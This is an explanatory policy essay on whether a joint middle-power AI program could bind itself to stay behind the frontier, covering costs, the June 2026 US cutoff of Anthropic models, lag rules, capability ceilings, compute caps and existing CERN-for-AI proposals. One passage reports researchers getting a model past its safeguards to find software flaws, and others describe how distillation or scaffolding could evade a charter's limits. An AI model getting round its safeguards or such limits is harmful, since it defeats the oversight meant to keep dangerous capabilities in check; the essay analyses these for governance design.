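# Could a joint middle-power AI program commit to staying behind the frontier?

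## What does it mean for a joint AI program to hold itself back?

In a joint AI program, several governments contribute money, computing power or staff to develop artificial intelligence. Several middle powers are considering such a program or have begun one. Middle powers here are states other than the United States and China that have real AI resources but no leading developer, such as Canada, Japan, France and South Korea. The founders of a joint program could aim for the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, or they could write a limit into its charter and promise to stay behind the leading developers or below a set level of ability. Such a promise is worth making only if outsiders can believe it and the program still benefits its members.

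### What the frontier is and what it costs

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are at the frontier, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are behind them. The leading companies do not release everything they build, so "public frontier" here means the best systems they have released.

To make a leading model, a developer trains a neural network on a vast amount of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips to adjust the network's internal numbers. The developer then trains the model further on harder material, such as problems that experts have marked. This takes chips, skilled staff, data and a great deal of money, and middle powers are much shorter of some of these than of others.

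Chips are the worst shortage. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. According to the memo, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, nearly fourteen times the combined 79,000 of the other six G7 members.

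The middle powers look better on staff, though perhaps not as much better as the memo suggests. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either work outside the United States and China or originally came from outside them. That count would include someone who left Toronto for California twenty years ago, or someone from a country that no coalition is likely to include. Data is a smaller obstacle. Most training data is public, and governments could jointly pay for the expensive part, which is labelling and annotation by experts.

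Cost estimates differ enormously, mostly because they cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues start from about $480 million for the leading training run of 2025, excluding staff. They assume this cost multiplies by 2.4 each year, which gives $6.6 billion by 2028. The computing cluster for such a run would by then cost more than $20 billion. They warn that the method has serious limitations, and they note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs to cost $5–10 billion as early as 2026, while their own figure for that year is a little over $1 billion.

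But a developer that wants to stay at the frontier needs much more than one run and one cluster. In *The Moonshot*, policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) estimates the total cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half of that, $275–300 billion, would buy about three million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and put them into data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts. Leicht argues that reports of Chinese models trained for a few million dollars are misleading because they cover only the final run, leaving out earlier experiments and the computing power used by a lab's own coding agents. Leicht concedes that the figures could be off by a lot and is confident only in the order of magnitude. Even so, the roughly €20 billion that the EU has committed to AI computing sites is about a twentieth of that estimate.

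### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues offer a reason why governments would consider spending on this scale. They argue that "AI bridge powers", their term for middle powers, must choose between two kinds of vulnerability if they can't build frontier systems.

If a middle power adopts American or Chinese AI systems, it becomes dependent on the supplier. The supplier's government could copy sensitive data that passes through the models, reserve the best capabilities for its own side, or threaten to degrade or end the service. The systems also have the supplier's values built in, and the terms of trade may worsen once the customer has no alternative. If the middle power instead limits its use of foreign systems, it stays independent but grows weaker, because countries that use frontier AI pull ahead in productivity, science and military operations. The gap may widen quickly if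 AI speeds up its own development.

This choice is more painful the more the best systems outperform the cheap alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026), calls that gap the frontier premium. If the premium is small, a government loses little by refusing the foreign service and running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, on hardware at home. Abecassis and colleagues expect a large premium, which would leave governments facing the full dilemma, and they propose a joint program that competes at the frontier.

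### The cutoff of June 2026

When they published, in November 2025, the threat of a cutoff was hypothetical. Seven months later it happened.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

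The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, though Anthropic had a lot to lose in the dispute. The merits hardly mattered to foreign governments, because they had no part in the decision either way.

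Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown showed the danger of relying on a few models and compared it to the systemic risks of the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). At the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains a few days later, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement to get around the block (Clubic, 2026, *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*). Less than two weeks before the order, Winter-Levy recalls, Anthropic had announced it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

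Leicht reads the episode as a response to a domestic cybersecurity worry. Officials used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. That ought to trouble allies more than hostility would. If this reading is right, diplomacy offers limited protection, since an ally cannot easily bargain over a measure that had nothing to do with it.

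On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of its newest model in a similar but milder way. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, announced that at the government's request the company would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Quartz (2026) put the number at roughly 20. A Commerce Department centre tested the model during this limited release, and general release followed on 9 July, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026).

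Sources disagree on whether this was legally a restriction. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", and OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Critics quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) saw an improvised licensing regime with no published criteria. The preview also shut out nearly all American customers, so it is weaker evidence about foreign dependence than the order to Anthropic.

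In June 2026 the US government showed that it can end foreign access to a frontier system within hours, without warning, and that it was willing to do so. Foreign users lost only Anthropic's best public model, for nineteen days. The company's other models stayed available throughout, and no hospital or ministry abroad had to give up AI. Winter-Levy expects more aggressive restrictions if progress accelerates.

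### The worry on the other side

A joint program at the frontier would solve the dependency problem but might create another by adding to competitive pressure. Developers who fear being overtaken by a rival have a reason to test less and release sooner, and governments that see AI as a source of military power have a reason to let them. The United States and China now compete mainly with each other, and a publicly funded third bloc would give both another rival.

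The program would also be in a hurry. Abecassis and colleagues warn that time is running out and call for rapid action, but they also expect the program's commitment to responsible development to improve other developers' practices, because developers compete for scarce researchers. It is far from obvious which effect would be stronger. The main reason to consider a limit at all is that a program founded for safety and sovereignty could leave everyone less safe.

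### Two ways to promise restraint

A follower-only mandate is a founding rule that the program's systems must stay some distance behind the frontier. For example, the charter might forbid the program to train any model more capable than the best one on public sale twelve months earlier. The distance here is a lag, the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. The limit rises as the leaders advance.

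A capability ceiling is a founding rule that the program's systems must not exceed a fixed level of ability, whatever other developers do. For example, a charter might rule out any system that can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

A follower-only mandate and a fixed ceiling can allow the same systems when a program opens. Suppose two programs start in January 2027, one with a twelve-month follower-only mandate and the other with a ceiling at the level the leaders had reached in January 2026. At first, neither may go beyond that level. In January 2030, the follower may build whatever the leaders had in January 2029, while the other program must still stop at the January 2026 level.

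A follower-only mandate and a capability ceiling protect against different things. Under a follower-only mandate, the program never reaches a dangerous ability first, which addresses the worry about racing. Its members also never fall more than a known distance behind, provided the program advances as fast as the mandate allows. But it will build the dangerous system a year after somebody else does. A ceiling permanently prevents the program from building that system, but the gap grows for as long as the leaders keep advancing, and eventually the members must again choose between dependency and weakness.

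A follower-only rule and a ceiling also have different effects if the leaders slow down. If the American and Chinese developers agreed to a pause, a follower-only program would have to stop within a year too, but a program with a ceiling above the current frontier could continue and overtake the leaders. A ceiling therefore commits a program to staying behind only if the founders set it low enough. Founders could also adopt both rules and follow whichever is stricter at the time.

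### Being behind and promising to stay there

Every middle-power developer is already behind the frontier, and not because a charter requires it. Leicht writes that firms such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere have not come close to parity with the frontier. Money does not guarantee parity either. Meta has plenty of chips and data but still struggled, and Abecassis and colleagues suggest this was partly because it had too few leading researchers. Some developers trail the frontier by a short and fairly steady interval. They are usually called fast followers, whether they choose that position or can do no better.

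A program's promise to stay behind the frontier means something only if the program could reach it. A country without a navy gives up nothing by promising not to blockade its neighbour, and the neighbour learns nothing from the promise. Likewise, nobody needs to trust a program to stay behind a frontier it cannot reach. Once the program could do better than its charter allows, it needs what political scientists call a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because breaking it would be hard, damaging to whoever broke it, or quickly noticed. A useful measure is breakout time, which is how long the program would need to reach the frontier once its members decided to drop the limit. Rivals can ignore the charter if the breakout time is ten years, but they have to rely on it if the breakout time is six months.

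Abecassis and colleagues think a joint program could do better. They argue that by pooling existing, planned and readily attainable computing capacity, its members could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would take significantly more investment. Leicht thinks reaching the frontier is conceivable only for governments that commit fully, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Given the money committed so far, Leicht's assessment looks more realistic. A program with a twentieth of the necessary budget would trail the leaders regardless of its charter, so a mandate to stay behind the frontier would not change what it built.

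Larger budgets or cheaper ways of training could change that. The US government could also hold the program back by refusing to sell it chips, which are in practice American designs, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. If a program runs a year behind the frontier, an outsider cannot tell from the lag alone whether its charter, its budget or American export controls are responsible.

Founders therefore have to trade credibility against usefulness. A promise to stay behind the frontier is most credible when the program lacks the resources to break it, but such a program is also the least likely to give members a system they would want to use in a cutoff. Each additional chip and researcher makes the program more useful but also shortens its breakout time, so its restraint depends more on the promise.

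## How would the limit be defined and measured?

Founders who want to limit a joint program have to decide what the limit applies to. They could require the program to lag behind the leaders, cap its tested ability, or cap the computation used in training regardless of test results. They could instead leave general ability unrestricted and ban particular abilities, such as hacking, or particular kinds of system, such as agents that work without supervision. Any of these rules could be written in one sentence of a charter, but measuring whether a program obeys it is much harder.

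### What a lag and a ceiling would allow

A lag and a ceiling are easiest to compare using the time horizon, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases the measure on how long human experts need for a task. METR has over a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and hires skilled professionals to do timed attempts at most of them. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it usually works several times faster than the expert.

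*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

These two figures are enough to work out what a charter would permit. If the frontier's horizon is H and doubles every d months, a program that must stay L months behind may have a horizon of at most H ÷ 2^(L/d). A six-month lag today allows 27 ÷ 2^(6/3.6), or about 8.5 hours. A twelve-month lag allows about 2.7 hours. The table projects these limits two years ahead, assuming the trend holds, and adds a ceiling that the founders fix at today's 27 hours.

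| Rule | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (public frontier) | 27 hours | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Six-month lag | 8.5 hours | 86 hours | 860 hours |
| Twelve-month lag | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 270 hours |
| Ceiling at 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Twelve-month lag or 27-hour ceiling, whichever is lower | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |

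The ceiling doesn't constrain the program on the day the founders sign it, because the program is allowed to match the leaders at that point. After one year it limits the program to a tenth of the frontier's horizon, and after two years to a hundredth. A ministry using the program's system after two years could give it a three-day job, while a competitor with frontier access could assign a job lasting well over a year.

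The horizon of the program with a twelve-month lag stays at about a tenth of the frontier's, but it still reaches 27 hours in November 2027. If models become dangerous at that level, others will have had a year to find out what goes wrong before the program builds such a model.

If the lower of the two limits always applies, the program follows the frontier until November 2027 and then stops advancing. The founders can change that date by changing the ceiling. A ceiling of 270 hours, for example, would start to limit the program in November 2028. This combined rule is the most attractive on paper for founders who worry about both racing and dangerous systems. But it requires them to measure both the frontier and the program's absolute ability, and each measurement has its own problems.

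The trend is also less certain than the table makes it look. In early December 2026, a twelve-month lag would permit a model as able as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. METR researcher Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave that model a horizon of about five hours, nearly twice the calculated limit. Part of the difference may come from METR's switch to harder tasks since then. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits its own trend to METR's data, in which the horizon of closed models doubles only every 5.5 months. At that rate, a twelve-month lag would leave the program with between a fifth and a quarter of the frontier's horizon.

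Progress could also accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that since October 2025 capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If horizons began to double every 1.8 months, a program twelve months behind would have a hundredth of the frontier's horizon. The same lag written into a charter could therefore be a tolerable handicap or make the program nearly useless, depending on how fast the frontier advances, which the founders do not control.

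They could instead define the lag as a ratio, always allowing the program a tenth of the frontier's horizon, which would keep it useful. But if horizons doubled every 1.8 months, the program would be only six months behind the frontier, and the rest of the world would have half as long to discover problems before the program reproduced them.

### Behind whom, and by which measure?

A follower-only mandate requires measuring both the program's best system and another developer's. Several groups have already encountered the difficulty of such comparisons in trying to estimate how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service.

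Abecassis and colleagues say open models lag by more than six months when they compare strategies for middle powers, but in the same memo's discussion of fast-following they mention a lag of only three months in certain capabilities. The shorter figure matches an average from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of general ability. Epoch AI has raised its average to four months for models since January 2026. Mozilla's fit to the time horizons gives 4.4 months.

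The newest estimate of the lag is shorter than earlier ones for the best open-weight model and longer for the best American one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a public closed model first matched or beat each open model's score to when the developer published the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed by 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, trailed by 177 days.

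Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on hacking than they do in Epoch AI's general average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the best open-weight model of June 2026 and found that it matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. This gave a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in the institute's earlier internal tests.

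The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. The analysis dates from some time after January 2025, so its figures may be out of date.

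So a program exactly as good as the best open-weight models would break a six-month mandate on Raschka's measure but probably meet it on Barry's. For "six months behind" to be a limit, the charter would have to name the tests, and it would also need to specify who runs them and how soon. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and does not promise to cover every notable release. In the spring of 2026, it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

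Measuring the lag as an average over many subjects creates another loophole. Abecassis and colleagues recommend that a joint program concentrate on a few promising areas where it could reach or surpass the frontier without matching the leaders' overall scale. Such a program could lead the world in automated biology, for example, and still trail by a year on a general index. Founders worried about being first to develop a dangerous capability would have to apply the lag separately to each area that worries them.

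The frontier itself is harder still to measure, because the leading developers keep some models private. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders know only what the companies choose to tell them about those models, and the companies have a commercial reason to say little. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. A joint program would be one of those developers, so it can hardly expect a better view of the true frontier than METR could publish.

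In practice, the charter would have to define the limit relative to the public frontier. At first, this would keep the program further behind than the charter requires. If the leaders' private models are six months ahead of their public ones, a program twelve months behind the public frontier is eighteen months behind the true one. But if the leaders stopped releasing their best work, the public frontier would stall, and the program would have to stall with it while the private models kept improving. The limit would in effect depend on release decisions by American companies and their government, although the members had founded the program to escape that kind of dependence.

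The cutoff of June 2026 shows how much the wording would matter. A sensible charter would count a model from its first release and keep counting it if it was later withdrawn, as Fable 5 was. A rule based on models "on public sale" would exclude Mythos 5, even though selected partners were using it.

A twelve-month mandate might not restrict a joint program at the moment. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that if the United States and China both stopped and nobody else did, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. A joint program that started that far behind would need to halve its lag before the mandate restricted it. (This is David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Adrien Abecassis who worked on the *Blueprint*.)

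### A fixed ceiling on tested ability

Under a capability ceiling, the program tests its own system and compares the result with a number in the charter. It does not need to know anything about its rivals, so their private models are not a problem. But the number has to represent the same level of capability every year, and current tests are not good enough for that.

Time-horizon estimates for strong models are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the doubling rate METR reported in November, that interval covers about thirteen months of progress. METR had too few long tasks to distinguish between strong models, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

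With uncertainty of that size, a 27-hour ceiling would be awkward to enforce. To be confident of staying below it, a program would have to keep the upper end of the interval under 27 hours, which would limit it to models with an estimated horizon of up to about five hours. If the charter applied the ceiling only to the central estimate, the program could build a model whose true horizon was far above 27 hours. METR's harder tasks should narrow the interval for today's models, but models have outgrown its tests before, and longer tasks take more expert time to calibrate.

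Estimates of how long human experts take on the tasks are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for this. If the estimates were systematically off by as much as people differ in speed, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting the attempts on which the experts failed raises horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

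Some measurement errors matter less for a follower-only mandate than for a fixed limit. If METR overestimates how long experts take on its tasks, it overestimates the time horizons of both the leader and the follower, and the gap between them hardly changes. Tests also rank models more reliably than they measure any one model's ability. Founders who want a ceiling could therefore define it by a model instead of a number, for example by forbidding any system that outperforms Claude Opus 4.5 on an agreed set of private tests. They would need lasting access to that model so that they could run it on every new test given to the program's systems.

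METR's scores may overstate what a system can do at work, because METR's tasks are well specified and a computer can mark them, which is rarely true of office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough, because the companies' tasks are messier and their methods differ from METR's. Still, if Naam is even approximately right, a ceiling that looks generous in hours could forbid systems that are only modestly useful at work. The tests may overstate dangerous abilities by less, since breaking into a computer is more like a METR task than running a department is.

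### Counting computation

A compute cap limits how much computation goes into training a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A cap is attractive because a developer can work out the total before a training run begins, whereas it can test a system only once the system exists. Computation also requires chips, which gives outsiders something physical to look for.

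A threshold on training computation can trigger safety duties or an outright ban. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, but may still build and sell the model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous system and because setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

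Either threshold would constrain a joint program immediately. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, according to Abecassis and colleagues. If each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for its class, the machine would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day and 10²⁵ in twelve days. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it marks both estimates as speculative.

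The difficulty is that developers keep getting more ability out of the same computation. Epoch AI's data show this clearly over several years. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 126 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as much, 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and scored 146. That is a 20-point gain, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. DeepSeek's own models also improved over a shorter period. Its R1 model of May 2025 took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 142, 4 points below V3.2, but the margins of error overlap, so that comparison proves little alone.

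If a charter had set an absolute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, it would have forbidden GPT-4 but allowed Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 148, slightly higher than Grok 4, which xAI trained with perhaps 86 times as much compute.

A fixed cap on computation therefore permits more capable systems over time. If the computation needed for a given score falls to a third each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP will permit in just over two years what takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. That rate is illustrative, and the comparison with Grok 4 suggests a faster one. AI systems that help find better training methods could speed this up further. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would address the problem by restricting research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Restricting research makes little sense for a joint program alone,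 because the rest of the world would keep publishing improvements. The program could instead lower its cap every year, but it would then need a reliable estimate of algorithmic progress, and the cap would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

A program could also get around a cap without breaking it. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The program could pay for access to the best American model, have it solve a million difficult problems, and train its own model on the solutions. The American developer has already spent the computation needed to find good answers, so the program needs only enough to imitate them. A recital of the EU Act counts computation used to produce synthetic training data, and a charter could do the same. That would cover the computation used to generate the million solutions, but not the larger amount used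 to train the American model, which the developer is unlikely to disclose. Distillation is less of a threat to a follower-only mandate, since a model trained this way usually remains behind the one it imitates.

The program could also use more computation after training, when people use the model. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and select the best, and none of this adds to the training total. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation on each answer. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.4 Pro less than two points above GPT-5.4, a small difference, but it may be greater on problems where a single attempt usually fails. A model tested with too little computation will look weaker than it is, so METR checks that each model had enough. A ceiling would have to specify how much computation to use in testing, or the program could stay under the ceiling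 by testing with little and then give users more.

A compute cap is better as an early trigger for testing than as the limit itself. Overseers can use it to identify, before a training run starts, that the resulting model will need careful testing. The EU uses its threshold in a similar way.

### Forbidding particular abilities

A charter could let the program approach the frontier in general but ban the abilities its founders fear, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Limiting all of the system's abilities to prevent these would also hold back its help with tax law and protein research, which seems wasteful. Moonshot has run something close to an experiment on banning only selected abilities.

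When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available systems can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material left in and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

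The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. This is probably because hacking depends heavily on skills that no developer wants to remove. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and write a program that makes it do something else. According to Kimi's announcement, K3.1 Pro is the K3 model with substantially more computation in the later stage of training, across hundreds of kinds of task. On one coding test, it scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. A model that good at programming will probably be good at hacking even if its training data contained little about hacking.

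Moonshot was trying only to reduce hacking ability, and other methods might do better. A program could train its model to refuse dangerous requests and keep the weights private so that users could not undo the training. That would limit what most users can get from the system, but the program's own staff could still use the ability. If the charter required the ability to be absent, and the program tested for it honestly, the program might have to stop improving its models at programming altogether. A ban on hacking would then work much like a general ceiling, and the members would lose one of the most useful things AI does.

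Bans on particular kinds of system are easier to state but also easier to evade. For example, a program could technically obey a ban on autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, by building a system that only answers questions. A member government could then turn that system into an agent within days by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it in a loop. METR uses scaffolds to test models as agents, and anyone with access to a model can write one.

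Founders might also want to rule out systems that greatly speed up AI research, because these could set off the rapid gains that make racing most dangerous. Anthropic has tried to define this threshold for itself. Under its July 2026 policy, the threshold is met when overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, the company wrote in documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from METR's report and the policy's own wording that Anthropic had already crossed it. This was disputed even though Anthropic had written the definition, included a number in it and held all the evidence. In a joint program, several governments would have to agree on whether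 the threshold had been met, and some of them would want to carry on.

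## How do CERN-for-AI proposals and existing programs handle the choice?

Many plans for a joint AI program are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory that twelve European states founded near Geneva in 1954. Few of those states could have paid for a large accelerator alone, but together they built some of the most powerful in the world. CERN is an odd model for restraint, since its purpose is to advance its field. Under its founding convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available, but there is no limit on how far its research may go.

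Most plans for a joint AI program cover who would pay for it, govern it and benefit from it, and many commit it to safe or trustworthy AI. Far fewer limit how capable its systems may become. Some avoid the question of a limit by having the program build a different kind of AI or do only basic research, and a few would limit other developers as well as the program.

### Proposals that aim for the frontier

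Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to "reach and then track or even surpass the AI frontier". They arrive at this goal by comparing four ways for a middle power to obtain advanced AI: buying access to closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national company, and joining a multinational partnership. They ask whether each option is competitive with the frontier, protects sovereignty, and is affordable for the country. They find that only the partnership meets all three criteria. The comparison doesn't include safety, so a program that deliberately stayed behind the frontier could only score worse than one that didn't.

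Abecassis and colleagues recommend five features, including a commitment to responsible development, for which they give practical reasons. Many researchers dislike working for secretive companies and might join a public project with better principles. Banks, hospitals and other demanding customers want tools they can control and rely on, and the authors think middle powers are well placed to supply them. These are decent reasons to build reliable systems, but they don't settle what the program should do if its next system looks dangerous.

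A joint program would need someone with the authority to stop a large training run if tests halfway through suggested the model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Abecassis and colleagues want member states to oversee the program while appointed leaders make the daily decisions, because slow consensus has hampered earlier multinational projects. Giving every member government a veto over training runs would create the slow process they want to avoid, but letting only the appointed leaders stop a run would leave the decision to people whose main task is to reach the frontier. They do not propose a small safety board with a narrow power to halt training, which might avoid both problems.

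They also leave the founders to decide what happens to a finished model. The partnership could license it, run it centrally for members, publish its weights, or combine these. This choice matters for safety almost as much as the training decision, because a program can withdraw a service it runs but cannot recall weights people have downloaded.

Abecassis and colleagues recognize that frontier models are becoming dangerous, noting that Anthropic added extra protection to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They infer that governments will try to stop developers from releasing such capable open models, so middle powers should build their own. The same evidence could equally support a capability ceiling, because if a model is too dangerous for Meta to publish, a joint program's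 members have some reason to ask whether they want a dozen governments to share it.

The memo allows for the program ending up behind the frontier, in which case members would still have gained datasets, trained staff, computing sites and better public services. But Abecassis and colleagues argue that only frontier-competitive systems would reduce the members' vulnerability, so they treat falling short as a partial failure that governments could tolerate.

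An older and cheaper plan, *CERN for AI*, puts more weight on safety. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues wrote it in 2024 for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, when a new European Commission was about to take office. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The plan would spend €30–35 billion over three years to give Europe the computing power to build its own frontier models. Researchers would work together at a single site, served by one to five computing centres.

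Much of the case for this plan is about scale. Juijn and colleagues counted some 32,000 AI chips in the EU's eight shared supercomputers, most of them from an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Because the EU spread its money across many sites, the budget for any single machine could buy no more than about 5,000 of Nvidia's next double-chip units, while Google had ordered 400,000.

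Juijn and colleagues make trustworthy AI the program's core mission, while the *Blueprint* treats responsible development as one of five features. They argue that making frontier AI safe and reliable is an unsolved scientific problem. In their view, Europe can't leave this problem to foreign companies that need to make a profit, or solve it through regulation alone. A public laboratory should therefore pursue several lines of research at once, in the hope that one works.

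This argument depends on the idea that researchers need to build frontier models to make them safe. That idea has some merit, because a laboratory that trains its own model can inspect and change every stage of training, whereas an outside researcher usually sees only the finished model. But METR and the UK's AI Security Institute do influential safety work without training any frontier models, because developers give them access. The better argument for owning a model is that access can end suddenly, as it did in June 2026. Even without access, a safety researcher could learn a lot from a year-old model.

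None of the nine features that Juijn and colleagues recommend is a limit on capability. The closest is their advice on security, which is to be open where responsible and secretive where necessary. That would help the program decide whether to publish a dangerous model it had already built.

The "Airbus for AI" is named after the aircraft maker that European governments supported for decades until it could compete with Boeing. The Public AI Network set out the idea in *An Airbus for AI* (2025), and Abecassis and colleagues adapted their comparison of strategies from it. Airbus is a better comparison than CERN for a program that has to find customers. But Airbus started well behind Boeing and intended to catch up, so a government that wanted a permanent follower would have little reason to choose the name.

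Leicht borrows the Airbus model too, mainly for its ownership structure, in which the public would bear the early risk and own the resulting laboratory. The $500 billion plan in *The Moonshot* is the most ambitious of these proposals, and the only one whose author invites readers to treat it as proof that the whole idea is hopeless. Leicht writes that some readers will see a plan that needs only willpower, while others will see a reductio ad absurdum.

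Taken as a plan, the proposal starts with the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. The project would copy the structure of today's leading AI companies, because Leicht thinks there is no time to experiment with another. About seven founders would lead 150 senior researchers and a technical staff of 3,000. Soon after the first computing clusters came online, they would produce a rudimentary first model a few months behind the frontier. If all went well, the project would deploy a frontier model within about two years of starting.

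So even the most ambitious program would be a follower at first. A follower-only mandate would start to constrain it only when it was about to catch up with the frontier, which is what its members had paid for.

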